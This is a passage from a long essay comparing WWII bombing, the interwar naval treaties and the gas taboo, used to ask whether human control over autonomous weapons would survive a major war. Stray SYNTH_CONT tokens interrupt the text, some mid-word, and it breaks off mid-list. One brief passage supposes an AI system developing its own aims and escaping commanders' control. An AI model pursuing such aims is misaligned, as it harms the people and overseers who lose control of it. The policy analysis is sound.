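In his order for the attack on Hamburg, Harris stated that the aim was to destroy the city. Between 24 July and 3 August 1943 his crews flew about 3,000 sorties there in four large night raids, and American bombers attacked the docks and factories on two of the days between. The British dropped strips of foil that jammed German radar, and lost 87 bombers, a loss rate of just under 3 per cent per sortie.

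On the night of 27 July 1943, in hot and very dry weather, more than 700 bombers started fires in Hamburg that merged into a firestorm. It drew in air with hurricane force and suffocated many people in their shelters. History Hit's *A Necessary Evil?* puts the dead at about 40,000, and other estimates for the whole series of raids range from about 34,000 to 43,000. Production in the city fell sharply but regained much of its former level within months, and Germany fought on for almost two more years.

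### The American path to Tokyo

American air commanders entered the war believing that well-armed bombers could fly by day and hit individual factories. They kept trying to do this in Europe after the British had given it up, despite heavy losses. On 14 October 1943 they lost 60 of the 291 bombers they sent against the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt.

Cloud was a more persistent problem than fighters. From the autumn of 1943, American crews used radar to bomb through it, but the radar could seldom show a factory, only a coastline or the rough shape of a city. The Eighth Air Force, the main American bomber force in Britain, eventually dropped about half its bombs using such methods. In late 1944, about two-fifths of the bombs it dropped by radar through complete cloud landed more than five miles from the target.

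Official American policy was still precision bombing, and reports usually named a rail yard or a factory as the target. Edward Luttwak, reviewing Overy's *The Bombing War* in the *London Review of Books*, notes that the Americans differed from the British in intent. That difference mattered most on clear days, when American crews could often hit their targets. Under heavy cloud, a raid on a rail yard could scatter bombs across a city much as a British area raid did.

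Against Japan, the Americans gave up the difference in intent as well. From November 1944 their new B-29 bombers tried to hit aircraft factories from about 30,000 feet, but violent winds and cloud spoiled their aim. General Curtis LeMay took over the force in January 1945 and soon decided to bomb at night with incendiaries, from 5,000 to 9,000 feet. He had most of the guns removed so each aircraft could carry more bombs. Planners had been preparing for such attacks since at least 1943, when the army built copies of Japanese houses in the Utah desert to test which incendiaries burned them best.

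On the night of 9–10 March 1945, 334 B-29s took off for Tokyo and 279 bombed it. They burned about 16 square miles of the most crowded part of the city and made about a million people homeless. The Americans lost 14 aircraft. Japanese authorities counted roughly 84,000 dead, but many historians estimate about 100,000, and some estimate more. By August the B-29s had burned large parts of more than 60 other Japanese cities.

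American officers justified the fire raids by arguing that Japanese families made weapons parts in small workshops at home, so a residential district was in effect a dispersed factory. There was some truth in this. American investigators found after the war that workshops and plants with fewer than 250 workers had produced about half of Tokyo's industrial output, but that Japan had almost stopped using home workshops for war production by 1944, before the raid.

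Overy says that Roosevelt, who made the 1939 appeal, seems to have had very few scruples about bombing. Roosevelt did not need to withdraw the appeal before the raid on Tokyo, because he had asked for promises from European governments that might join the war and had made those promises conditional on the enemy's conduct. Japan had been bombing Chinese cities since 1937.

### Could human control erode in the same way?

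The British case shows that a vague promise with no legal force can lose its meaning without anyone repealing it. The current American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is vaguer than Chamberlain's principles, which at least required crews to be able to identify a military target. In a long war, officials might first count an officer's approval of each target as human judgment, then approval of a list of targets, and later approval of a district in which drones could attack whatever their software classed as military. Each change would be small, and officials could still truthfully say that a human had exercised judgment.

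A bomber crew that could not pick out a factory in the dark could keep the promise to spare cities only by calling off the attack. British leaders found that hard to accept in 1940, when they had no other way to strike Germany. When an enemy jams the link to a drone, its operator can likewise keep a promise of human control only by calling off the attack, and commanders with a large stock of autonomous drones and few other weapons would feel similar pressure to go ahead.

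Something like the August raids could also happen today. If a software error sent a drone into an apartment block, the government under attack might not believe it was an error, particularly if the attacker had promised that a person approved every strike.

The law on bombing cities is far stronger than it was in 1939. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, prohibits attacks that treat separate military targets in a town as a single target, which rules out the kind of area bombing that Portal ordered. The United States is not a party, but it accepts that the laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks. Armed forces also now have weapons that can hit a single building, so they can no longer claim that the only alternative to bombing a whole district is doing nothing.

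The ban on indiscriminate bombing protects civilians whether or not a person controls the weapon, but it does little to preserve human control. If a drone chose an arms factory on its own and hit nothing else, the attack could comply with the ban and still break a promise that a human would approve each target.

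## Why did the naval arms treaties end before the Second World War began?

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 mainly limited the number and size of warships the great powers could own, whereas the promises about submarines and bombing limited how armed forces could use the weapons they already had. Japan lawfully ended the naval limits by giving two years' notice, and they expired on 31 December 1936. A weaker treaty replaced them, which limited the size of ships but not their number.

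### What the treaties limited

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned new battleships that they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy to stop the naval arms race. It applied mainly to capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but more lightly armoured battlecruisers. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each (text on ibiblio). Japan was allowed 315,000 tons, three-fifths of the American limit, according to Naval Gazing (2018).

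No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The tonnage was the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel. The five powers also abandoned their building programmes, agreed to scrap older ships and paused battleship building for ten years, but Britain could build two new battleships, and the United States and Japan could keep a few that they had finished or nearly finished.

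Japan had good reason to accept the lower figure. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. Without a treaty, the much richer United States could have outbuilt Japan.

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies began to compete in those. In London in 1930 the three largest naval powers agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept them. All five extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The London treaty's rules on submarine attacks had no expiry date.

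The three largest navies started only two battleships between the signing of the Washington treaty and the end of 1936, both of them British and allowed by the treaty. The treaties were not the only reason, because Congress was slow to pay even for the ships they permitted. It did not authorise building up to the full treaty limits until 1934, according to a U.S. Senate document.

### Japan gives notice

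Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. Papers Past's *NO RATIOS* reports that Hirosi Saito, the ambassador in Washington, told an audience in Philadelphia in November 1934 that Japan would end the treaty. He delivered the formal notice on 29 December. The accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, cited the treaty's termination clause and denied that Japan intended any "naval aggrandisement". But in October the Japanese navy had already asked its designers to start work on a battleship far above the limit.

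The American response was mild. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty, and noted that governments had two years to consider what to do next. An American official wrote in a State Department telegram that Japan was doing "something she has a legal right to do". He contrasted this with Japan's breach of the Nine-Power Treaty, another 1922 agreement, which was meant to protect China.

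At a new conference in London, Japan proposed a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every navy. Davis, the chairman of the American delegation, replied that equal fleets would not make countries equally secure (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). A country with few distant commitments could keep its whole fleet near home, while one with long sea routes and scattered possessions had to divide its ships. A Japanese fleet as large as the American one would therefore have been much stronger in Japan's own waters. Neither side would give way, and Japan left the conference on 15 January 1936. The other delegations were relieved, according to Papers Past's *JAPAN WITHDRAWS*.

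Britain had already used part of the warning time to plan new battleships. In January 1936 the government approved a schedule for ten by 1940–41, according to Navy General Board, a naval history website. British shipyards laid down the first two on 1 January 1937, the day after the old treaties expired. Japan started building the Yamato, the first of its giant battleships, that November.

### How 35,000 tons became 45,000

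The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in London in March 1936. It had no limits on total tonnage, because only Britain and the United States were willing to continue them. The 35,000-ton limit on each battleship remained, and the maximum gun size fell to 14 inches. Each party also had to give the others details of a new warship at least four months before starting to build it.

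Japan was free to build larger ships, so the drafters included escalator clauses, which let the parties exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did not observe them. If any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the 14-inch gun limit by 1 April 1937, the maximum would automatically return to 16 inches. Britain planned to ask Japan not to "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to a State Department telegram, but Japan would not accept the smaller gun. Britain could not wait for the answer and had already ordered 14-inch guns for five battleships. The Americans, on a later schedule, switched to 16-inch guns.

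Raising the tonnage limit took more work under Article 25, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Any party could invoke the article if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits. That party had to tell the others how far it wanted to depart from the limits and why, and all of them then had to try to keep the departures small. After three months, each party could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required, unless they had agreed otherwise. The article did not specify what evidence of the outsider's ship a party needed.

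By early 1938 there were reports that Japan was building battleships of about 43,000 tons. On 5 February the three governments asked Japan for explicit assurances that the reports were wrong. The British foreign secretary told parliament that without these assurances the three would "resume their liberty of action" (Hansard, 1938). Japan refused to disclose its plans. Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH* says Japan's reason was that a weaker navy needed secrecy.

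On 8 March Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that the United States had "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship above the limit. He preferred to use Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances, and read it as allowing larger ships. This reading was strained because Article 26 mentions only changes to a country's building programme. Within days Roosevelt's government agreed to use Article 25 instead. It proposed telling the other parties that Japan's refusal left "no alternative" but to accept the reports.

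Britain and the United States gave notice at the end of March, starting the three months. France said it would build larger ships only if another European power did. It wanted a new limit as soon as possible because it feared that other continental navies would otherwise build bigger ships of every kind. Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that Lord Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, argued that any reasonable limit, "even a high one", was better than none. Britain wanted a limit of about 40,000 tons, partly because the docks in its home yards were too narrow for the ships it expected to need if the limit were 45,000.

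The Americans had at first refused any new maximum, but then offered 45,000 tons. In May Roosevelt approved an instruction to tell Britain that the alternative was no limit at all. The three governments signed a protocol for 45,000 tons on 30 June. Britain signed a similar one with Germany that day and said it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard (1938).

The reports that Japan was building above the limit were correct, but they greatly underestimated the size of its ships. The Yamato weighed more than 60,000 tons, and the parties would probably have chosen a higher limit if they had known. Still, the clause saved part of the agreement by letting them keep a maximum, though it was the lowest figure that the country wanting the largest ships would accept. Without the clause, they could have followed the 35,000-ton rule while Japan ignored it, or abandoned limits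 altogether.

### Germany's hidden tonnage

In a separate agreement with Britain in June 1935, Germany promised to keep its fleet to 35 per cent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's fleets. Both governments called the agreement "permanent and definite". A second agreement, in July 1937, applied the size limits of the London treaty to German ships.

The battleship Bismarck, which Germany had started a year earlier, officially weighed 35,000 tons. Her true weight, on the treaty's definition, was nearly 41,700 tons, according to Weapons and Warfare, so the official figure left out about a sixth of it. The false figure also made the German fleet look smaller when the two governments compared total tonnage. In November 1937 a London newspaper, citing a German naval yearbook, reported that Germany was building two 35,000-ton battleships and was within its 35 per cent share (Papers Past,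 *GERMAN NAVY*). The protocol of June 1938 would have allowed a ship of Bismarck's real size, but Germany did not correct the figure.

Italy also cheated when it started the battleship Littorio in 1934, while the Washington treaty was in force, and declared her at 35,000 tons although she weighed more than 40,000. Navy General Board argues that only Britain, France and the United States felt obliged to keep to the limits. Accusing another government of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law, and nobody had the evidence to support the charge.

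On 27 April 1939, after Britain had guaranteed Poland's independence, Germany declared that a British policy of "encirclement" had removed the basis of the 1935 agreement. It promised to keep the size limits of 1937. Britain answered that neither agreement let one side withdraw alone in this way, and that Germany had not asked for the consultation that the 1935 text required (*Notenwechsel über die deutsch-britischen Flottenvereinbarungen* (1939) prints both memoranda). Britain had the better legal argument, and Germany's complaint was at least partly a pretext, since Hitler had approved a building plan in January that would have taken the fleet well past its share under the 1935 agreement. In July a German yard started a battleship designed to weigh more than 50,000 tons, which broke the promise to keep the size limits.

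### Did the treaties fail?

Critics can point out that the limits disappeared when they were most needed. They held in the 1920s, when none of the five powers was close to fighting another, and lapsed as Japan and Germany prepared for expansion. They also put honest governments at a disadvantage. In May 1941 the Bismarck, which was heavier than Germany had declared, fought the Prince of Wales, which had 14-inch guns because Britain had followed the treaty. The treaties also didn't change what Japan wanted. Its navy was designing a ship nearly twice the permitted size while its diplomats discussed disarmament.

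Defenders can answer that the treaties were meant to prevent a ruinous shipbuilding race, not a war, and that they did this for as long as the main powers wanted them to. Scharre and Lamberth call them unsuccessful in the long term but credit them with 14 years of naval limits. No treaty could have forced Japan to remain a party, but the Washington treaty required it to give two years' notice before leaving. Leaving may also have been a mistake for Japan, for the reason Katō gave in 1922. In 1940 Congress authorised an increase of about 70 per cent in the American fleet, which Japan could not match.

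As their defenders say, the treaties restrained the three largest navies up to 1934, while each thought that its rivals would otherwise build more. But this is little evidence that a restraint would survive a major war, because these treaties were never meant to. Under Article 24 of the 1936 treaty, a party at war could suspend any or all of its obligations by notifying the others, if it considered its naval defence materially affected.

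### Limits on possession and limits on use

The naval limits ended before the war because warships take years to build. Japan started building the Yamato in November 1937 and commissioned her in December 1941, just after Pearl Harbor. If Japan had waited for war to leave the treaties, the ship might have arrived too late to fight. A state that expects to need a weapon in a war has to break or leave any limit on possessing it before the war starts. If it leaves by formal notice, its rivals learn of the danger before the weapon exists.

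A government can wait until war begins to break a limit on how a weapon is used. The United States had nothing to gain from renouncing the submarine rules in peacetime, when it had no enemy ships to sink, and Admiral Stark needed only one message to discard them. Governments can therefore observe such a rule sincerely until the first day of a war, so other states can learn little from their peacetime compliance about what they will do once it starts. Preparations may still give some warning, since Stark's staff had planned the change for months, but they did so in secret.

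Commitments to human control limit both which weapons a military can own and how it can use them. The design rules and senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 affect what the Pentagon can own. But commanders are also expected under the directive to exercise judgment when they use the weapons, and a commander could stop doing so once a war began.

The design rules would give other states the most warning if they barred weapons from carrying the equipment needed to attack without human approval. If a drone had no sensors or computer capable of finding a target, an army that wanted it to attack alone would have to build new drones, and rivals might notice the tests, contracts or factories. But the directive does not require armies to leave this equipment out. Many drones will carry it because it also helps operators find targets, and a software update may then be enough to remove the need for approval.

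Rivals would also find it harder to detect a breach of a commitment to human control than an oversized battleship. Germany understated the displacement of a ship more than 800 feet long by thousands of tons without being caught. Nobody can tell by looking at a drone whether it will wait for an operator's permission to attack, and inspectors who checked its software one day could not be sure it would be the same the next.

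An escalator clause might still help. Suppose a group of states agreed that a person must approve every attack on a crewed ship, and an outsider then refused to deny reports that its drones attacked such ships without human approval. The group could consult for three months and agree to allow autonomous attacks on warships far from civilian shipping, but still require human approval everywhere else. The Pentagon's current waiver requires no consultation with other states and sets no new limit. But the procedure suits peacetime, because a navy losing ships to the outsider's drones would not wait three months for permission to respond.

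If human control follows the naval pattern, governments will loosen the rules on design before a war starts. Planners who expect to fight in three years will want to have weapons that can choose their own targets ready when the war begins, and they will have time to change the rules openly and lawfully. Once armies own those weapons, human control will depend on commanders deciding not to let them choose targets, the kind of restraint that failed for submarines and bombers.

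## Why did some restraints hold through major wars?

The limits on submarines and bombing collapsed in the Second World War, but the ban on using poison gas held almost completely on the battlefields of Europe. Like those limits, the ban covered a weapon that both sides had and needed only an order to use. Scholars disagree about why neither side gave that order, and their explanations lead to different forecasts for human control over weapons.

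### Gas in two world wars

An earlier ban on gas had failed. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague prohibited projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Germany argued that this was lawful because it had fired no projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Germany had already fired gas shells twice, without effect. Britain retaliated with chlorine a few months later, and by 1918 the armies had fired about 66 million gas shells. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

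The Geneva Protocol of 1925 again banned the use of gas, although many states reserved the right to reply in kind. Britain and Germany promised each other in 1939 that they would not use it first. Both still prepared for gas warfare, and Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They also made threats, and in 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that the Allies would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on Soviet troops. This alarmed his military chiefs, who had no way to check a Soviet claim of a German gas attack.

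*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) describes how both sides played down several incidents that could have started a gas war. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German army assumed, on little evidence, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. Gas drifted over the town, and the Allies told doctors to describe the injuries only in general terms. At Anzio, according to a British official's later account, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it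 was an accident.

### Why nobody gave the order

Fear of retaliation is the best-known explanation. Both sides had bombers and crowded cities, so a general who used gas at the front risked a gas attack on civilians at home. German chemists had invented nerve agents far deadlier than mustard gas, but German leaders' advisers wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too.

The armies also had little use for gas. German commanders won their early victories by moving fast, and gas would have contaminated the ground they wanted to cross, while its munitions would have taken up room in their supply columns. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began and that raw materials then ran short. British officers disliked gas because they looked down on technical specialists and remembered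 civilian chemists interfering in the First World War.

Some leaders personally objected to gas. President Roosevelt detested it and announced in 1943 that the United States would use it only in retaliation. Hitler almost certainly had no general objection to poison, since he had people murdered in gas chambers, though writers often mention that he had suffered a gas attack as a soldier in 1918.

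Churchill had few scruples about using gas. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, he asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded assessment of using it on Germany. He thought moral objections absurd, since everyone had used gas in the previous war, and said he would use it if it were a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. The planners saw one possible use, breaking through German lines if the Allied advance stalled in Italy or France. But they expected retaliation against British civilians and doubted that gas would be decisive. The chiefs, led by the air force, did not want to give up bomb loads of explosives and incendiaries that they believed were working. Churchill was unconvinced and complained that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time", but he gave way.

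The episode is good evidence that the restraint did not depend on the leader's conscience. Churchill held back because of military advice about how useful gas would be and the risk of retaliation. His remark about parsons suggests that he also expected moral opposition, but he would probably have overridden it if the chiefs had told him gas would win the war.

Countries were much less restrained in using gas against people who could not retaliate in kind. Italy sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Japan repeatedly used gas in China, which had no gas of its own. Germany murdered millions of people in the Holocaust, many of them with gas.

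### What armies think war is for

Legro asks why some accidents in the Second World War led to escalation while others did not. He attributes the difference to organisational culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. In his account, a service that favours the forbidden method treats an enemy's accident as a provocation, while a service that dislikes the method accepts excuses.

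Legro compares this cultural explanation with three others. In the first, escalation results from the confusion of battle, and in the second, from each side's fear that the enemy will strike first. In the third, all armed services push for escalation because they want freedom of action. He tests the four theories on seven British and German cases involving submarines, bombing and gas. By his count, the cultural theory predicts the outcome in all seven. The third alternative gets three right, and the other two get two each, with one case unclear.

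The German air force punished an apparent mistake more harshly than the German navy did. When air force crews bombed London by mistake in August 1940, their superiors sent them to the infantry. The submarine captain who sank the liner Athenia, also apparently by mistake, received only a mild rebuke. The air force had trained mainly to support the army, while the submarine service saw attacks on merchant ships as its main job. Churchill responded to the London accident by bombing Berlin. Britain's air force had taught for 20 years that bombing could break a nation's morale, and its early chief, Hugh Trenchard, kept officers who agreed with him.

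But Legro judged both the cultures and the outcomes himself, and all seven cases come from two countries in one war. Culture is also hard to separate from usefulness. The German army disliked gas partly because gas slowed it down. A better test is a service whose culture ran against a forbidden method that had become very useful. The US Navy in 1941 fits, because it had trained its submariners to fight warships. That culture slowed the campaign against Japanese merchant ships but did not prevent it.

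### Do treaties and threats restrain armies?

Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, uses many more cases. He and his assistants rated how well states obeyed the laws of war in twentieth-century conflicts. Each case covers one state's conduct towards one enemy on one issue, such as Germany's treatment of British prisoners. They multiplied scores for the seriousness and frequency of violations, then grouped the results into four levels. Of 947 cases with evidence, 41 per cent showed no violations and 32 per cent minor or infrequent ones. Another 21 per cent showed frequent major violations, and in 6 per cent the state more or less ignored the rule.

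Enemies tended to behave alike, and in more than 90 per cent of comparisons they were no more than one level apart. Morrow used statistical methods to separate each side's influence on the other, and found that states answered violations with violations. This response was between 28 and 162 per cent stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. His earlier article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) reports that ratification was also associated with better behaviour by democracies, but not by other governments.

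Of the eight issues Morrow compared, compliance was best on gas and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow thinks this is because a soldier can shoot a civilian without permission but can use gas only if commanders issue it. When commanders order a violation, the enemy can be fairly sure who is responsible, so threatening retaliation makes more sense.

His method, however, overstates how well the ban on gas held. He counted a state as obeying the ban if specialist histories reported no use, and he assumed that any state could have made gas if it wanted to, so a poor country that never considered gas counts as a success. He also ranks compliance with the rules on bombing above compliance with those on the treatment of prisoners, which seems odd given the bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo. The ranking averages results across many wars, so a small war without city bombing can offset a much larger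 one in which bombers killed hundreds of thousands of people.

The record of prisoners of war fits his theory better. Roughly one in 25 British and American prisoners died in German hands, compared with more than half of Soviet prisoners. Britain, the United States and Germany had all joined the 1929 convention on prisoners, unlike the Soviet Union, and each side held prisoners whom the other wanted back. But Nazi racial policy probably mattered more than the Soviet Union's absence from the convention, because Germany planned to starve people in the east before it had captured any Soviet soldiers.

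Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, are more sceptical about treaties. They studied intentional killings of civilians in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. States that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer civilians than states that had not, even when both sides had joined or the state was a democracy. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas and when they had expansive aims. The results were much the same without the two world wars.

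These findings conflict less with Morrow's than they seem to. Valentino and colleagues counted civilian deaths, and Morrow also found the worst compliance on the treatment of civilians, but he studied prisoners, the wounded, gas and war at sea as well. Treaties may help where commanders can control whether their troops break the rules and the enemy can retaliate, but may do little to protect civilians. Morrow's more favourable results could also partly reflect which states join treaties, since a government that already intends to comply has less reason to refuse.

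### Does restraint fail early or late?

Alexander Downes, a political scientist, argues in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) that states attack civilians mainly when a long war of attrition makes them desperate to win or to save their own soldiers, or when they want to seize land and remove the people on it. Valentino and colleagues reach similar results on attrition using data on how many civilians a state killed, whereas Downes recorded only whether it had targeted them.

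Morrow, by contrast, expects violations to come early, because a state has no reason to wait if breaking a rule brings a military advantage. If the first violation comes late, he expects the winning side to commit it, to force a quick surrender while it has little to fear from retaliation. A summary of his later book, *Order within anarchy*, reports that violations occurred early in wars.

The submarine and bombing cases support both accounts. The United States dropped the prize rules on its first day at war, but Germany began its 1917 submarine campaign, and Britain adopted area bombing, only when they saw few other ways to win. Gas is harder to explain on Downes's account, because Germany did not use it even as the regime collapsed. In early 1945 Germany used scarce transport to move its chemical stocks away from the advancing Allies. The high command proposed telling the Allies where the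 depots were, but Hitler refused. One historian whom Legro cites suggests that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks that his officers did not carry out.

Downes's explanation concerns attacks on civilians. Desperation may lead a state to break a restraint only if doing so offers some hope of success. In 1917, German leaders thought submarines could win the war. By 1945, using gas could not have saved Germany and would have exposed its cities to retaliation. A commitment to human control that survived the first month of a war would therefore still be at risk later, if one side was losing and autonomous weapons seemed to offer a chance to avoid defeat.

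### Stigma and simple rules

Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that retaliation and military usefulness cannot fully explain the restraint on gas. Governments condemned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had an effective one, so gas had a bad reputation from the start. In his view, this stigma helps explain why armies were so poorly prepared to use gas.

Price has some good evidence from the Pacific. American troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, yet some of their leaders considered gas illegitimate for the same task. Gas does not seem crueller than fire, and by 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States. Nina Tannenwald makes a similar case about nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, though North Vietnam had none, and she argues that American leaders had come to regard them as unacceptable.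 Those leaders also had reason to hold back because they feared the Soviet Union and China and doubted what nuclear weapons could achieve against guerrillas.

In the essay collection *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025), Trabucco attributes the strength of today's taboo on gas partly to the inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. These inspectors may explain why so many states have destroyed their chemical weapons, but they cannot explain the restraint during the Second World War, because no such inspectors existed in 1939.

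Scharre and Lamberth combine several of these ideas. They divide the conditions for arms control into desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable if the weapon seems more horrible than useful. It is feasible if the rule is clear, armies can follow it in practice, each side can tell whether the other is complying, and only a few states need to agree. Gas met most of these conditions. "No gas" was easy to understand, unlike rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others. By 1939 armies also knew that gas would probably not win a war, which they had not known in 1915.

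Scharre and Lamberth, unlike Morrow, think that the legal status of an agreement makes little difference to whether it holds. They find that fear of retaliation matters more, even for minor weapons. In the First World War, for example, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it.

### One famous success

The absence of gas warfare in Europe during the Second World War is a weak test of these theories because nearly all of them predict it. Gas was not very useful, both sides could retaliate, officers disliked it and the public hated it. If any one of these conditions had been missing, the restraint might or might not have held. British and German restraint are also not independent cases, since British leaders knew what German leaders were doing and both had lived through the gas attacks of 1915.

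People remember the restraint of the Second World War better than later failures. Iraq used gas for years in its war with Iran in the 1980s, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. The gas was effective because many Iranian soldiers lacked good protection, and Iran at first had no gas of its own to retaliate with. The taboo against gas dated from before 1939, but it did not stop Iraq. This suggests that stigma can fail when a weapon is useful and the enemy can't retaliate in kind, though it may still have an effect when the military case is closer.

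The essay on the ICRC blog argues that not every promise ends when a state fights for survival, and it gives examples from the First World War. In 1915 France felt obliged to justify bombing the German town of Ludwigshafen by saying that its factories made poison gas. In 1917 President Wilson refused to let American airmen join bombing that served no clear military need. Such cases show that governments still cared how neutrals and their own citizens judged them, though governments can usually find an excuse when they need one.

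### How human control compares with gas

The table applies the main conditions to a war between the United States and China, the two states most likely to fight a major war with large numbers of autonomous weapons.

| Condition | Who stresses it | Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Human control in a major war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of the forbidden act | Scharre and Lamberth | Low: it slowed armies, and troops had masks | High when links fail or attacks come in seconds; lower for planned strikes |
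| Ability to retaliate in kind | Morrow | High on both sides | High, but retaliation may not be much of a threat |
| Visibility of violations | Scharre and Lamberth | High: gas causes recognisable injuries | Low: the wreckage looks the same |
| Organisational culture | Legro | Hostile to gas | Mixed: officers value command, but new drone units will value autonomy |
| Stigma | Price and Tannenwald | Strong, and older than the war | Weaker: many people fear "killer robots", but navies have used autonomous defences for decades |
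| Length of the war | Downes; Valentino and colleagues | More than five years, without a collapse | A long war would add pressure, and the first days might be enough |

Commitments to human control look weaker than the restraint on gas in most rows of the table. The largest difference is in military value. A gas attack offered a temporary advantage with known drawbacks, while a drone that can attack without a communications link may be the only kind that still works under enemy jamming.

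The threat of retaliation would probably deter the use of autonomous weapons less than it deterred the use of gas. An army that used gas risked having its own troops and cities gassed. If an army lets its drones choose their own targets, its enemy can do the same, but both may think they can fight well on those terms, and the side with better software might prefer them. Retaliation would deter more if autonomous weapons were much more likely to kill civilians or start a nuclear crisis.

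Morrow's findings on who can commit violations are mildly encouraging. Leaders who want restraint can enforce it if only senior headquarters can unlock a drone's autonomous mode, as with the use of gas. If any platoon can switch modes in the field, human control is more like the treatment of prisoners, where soldiers often break the rules against orders. Less encouragingly, Morrow also found that compliance was worse in deadlier wars and worst of all among democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty. Bombing accounted for about a third of that last effect. There is currently no treaty on human control for democracies to ratify.

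### Commanders want weapons that obey

The best argument that human control would survive is that commanders have their own reason to keep it, even without treaties, stigma or the threat of retaliation. A weapon that escapes their control may kill their own side. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. An army in a major war would have thousands more weapons in the air and far more chances to make such mistakes.

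Boyd, a former US Army officer, gives a technical reason in his essay to expect the problem to last. AI software works with probabilities, so its outputs are never completely certain, and it makes more mistakes when a situation differs from the examples it was trained on. War constantly produces such situations, and an enemy will try to create more. An AI system that developed its own aims would be worse, because its mistakes might not be random. On this argument, a commander's need to be able to stop the weapons grows as a war becomes more dangerous.

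Admirals had no such reason to keep the prize rules, so nuclear weapons are a closer precedent. American leaders had locks fitted to these weapons to prevent anyone from firing one without permission, and they didn't need a treaty to persuade them.

But self-interest protects reliable control, which is different from human approval of each attack. Suppose a colonel sends 100 drones against a river crossing and wants them to stay in the area, attack only enemy vehicles, leave friendly troops alone and stop when told. None of this requires a person to approve each target. If the enemy jams the link, a rule requiring approval would make the drones useless, while drones with good software and strict limits on where and when they may attack could still carry out the attack. The nuclear locks are similar, since one authorised order can release many weapons.

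Human approval does not guarantee good control. After the Patriot accidents, Pentagon advisers found that crews had learned to trust the system's software. A crew that approves whatever the computer recommends adds little protection. This strengthens the case for replacing approval with better testing and tighter limits, but it also gives officials a respectable argument for dropping approval in wartime.

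Commanders' self-interest protects their own soldiers better than it protects civilians. If a drone mistakes a friendly tank for an enemy one, the officer who sent it has an immediate problem. The officer may have no such problem if it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, particularly if nobody investigates, even though a person who had to approve the attack might have noticed the bus.

Self-interest may also become a weaker reason for restraint as weapons improve. At Loos in September 1915, the wind blew British chlorine back over British troops, which gave their commanders good reason to distrust gas. But they kept using it. Both sides put gas into artillery shells and mortar bombs, which let them choose where it landed, and then used far more of it. If engineers make autonomous weapons that follow orders reliably enough, commanders will have less reason to insist on approving each attack.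 Boyd expects armed forces to make hard choices about human control as their security worsens. A losing army might accept much less reliable software than it would in peacetime.

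## Is human control a clear enough line to hold?

Armies could keep the ban on gas partly because everyone understood what it forbade. The economist Thomas Schelling drew on this case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) to argue that enemies who cannot negotiate tend to settle on simple, conspicuous limits. If he was right, a commitment to human control is more likely to survive a major war when both sides can easily tell what counts as human control.

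### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

Schelling's argument has five steps:

1. Enemies can share an interest in a limit. Each may prefer a different one, but both would rather accept any of several limits than fight with none.
2. In a war they can seldom negotiate the details, so they bargain tacitly, through what they do and what they hold back from doing.
3. Each side will hold back only if it expects the other to hold back at the same point. Both must therefore arrive at the same limit without discussing it.
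4. People who have to make the same choice without talking pick whatever stands out because it is simple, unique or familiar.
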